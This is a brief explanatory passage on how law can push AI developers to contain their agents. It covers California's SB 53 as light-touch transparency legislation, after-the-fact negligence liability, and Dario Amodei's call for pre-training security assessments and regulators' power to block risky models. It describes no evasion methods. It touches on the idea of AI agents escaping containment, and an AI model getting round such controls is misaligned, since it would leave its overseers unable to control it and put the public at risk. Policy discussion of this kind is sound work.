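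Some laws do bind AI developers. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, but Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* describes it as relatively light-touch transparency legislation. Such a law can force a company to disclose its safety practices without requiring specific containment controls. Courts can also hold companies liable for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. This gives companies a financial reason to contain their agents, but a court usually decides what was reasonable only after someone has been harmed.

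Amodei doesn't think self-regulation is enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. He wants a law that requires frontier developers to assess their security before they train or internally deploy a new model, and that lets regulators block models that pose unacceptable risks. Under such a law, a company that loosened its containment too far could lose permission to train its next model, so companies would have a reason to keep the controls even if they cost more than they saved.
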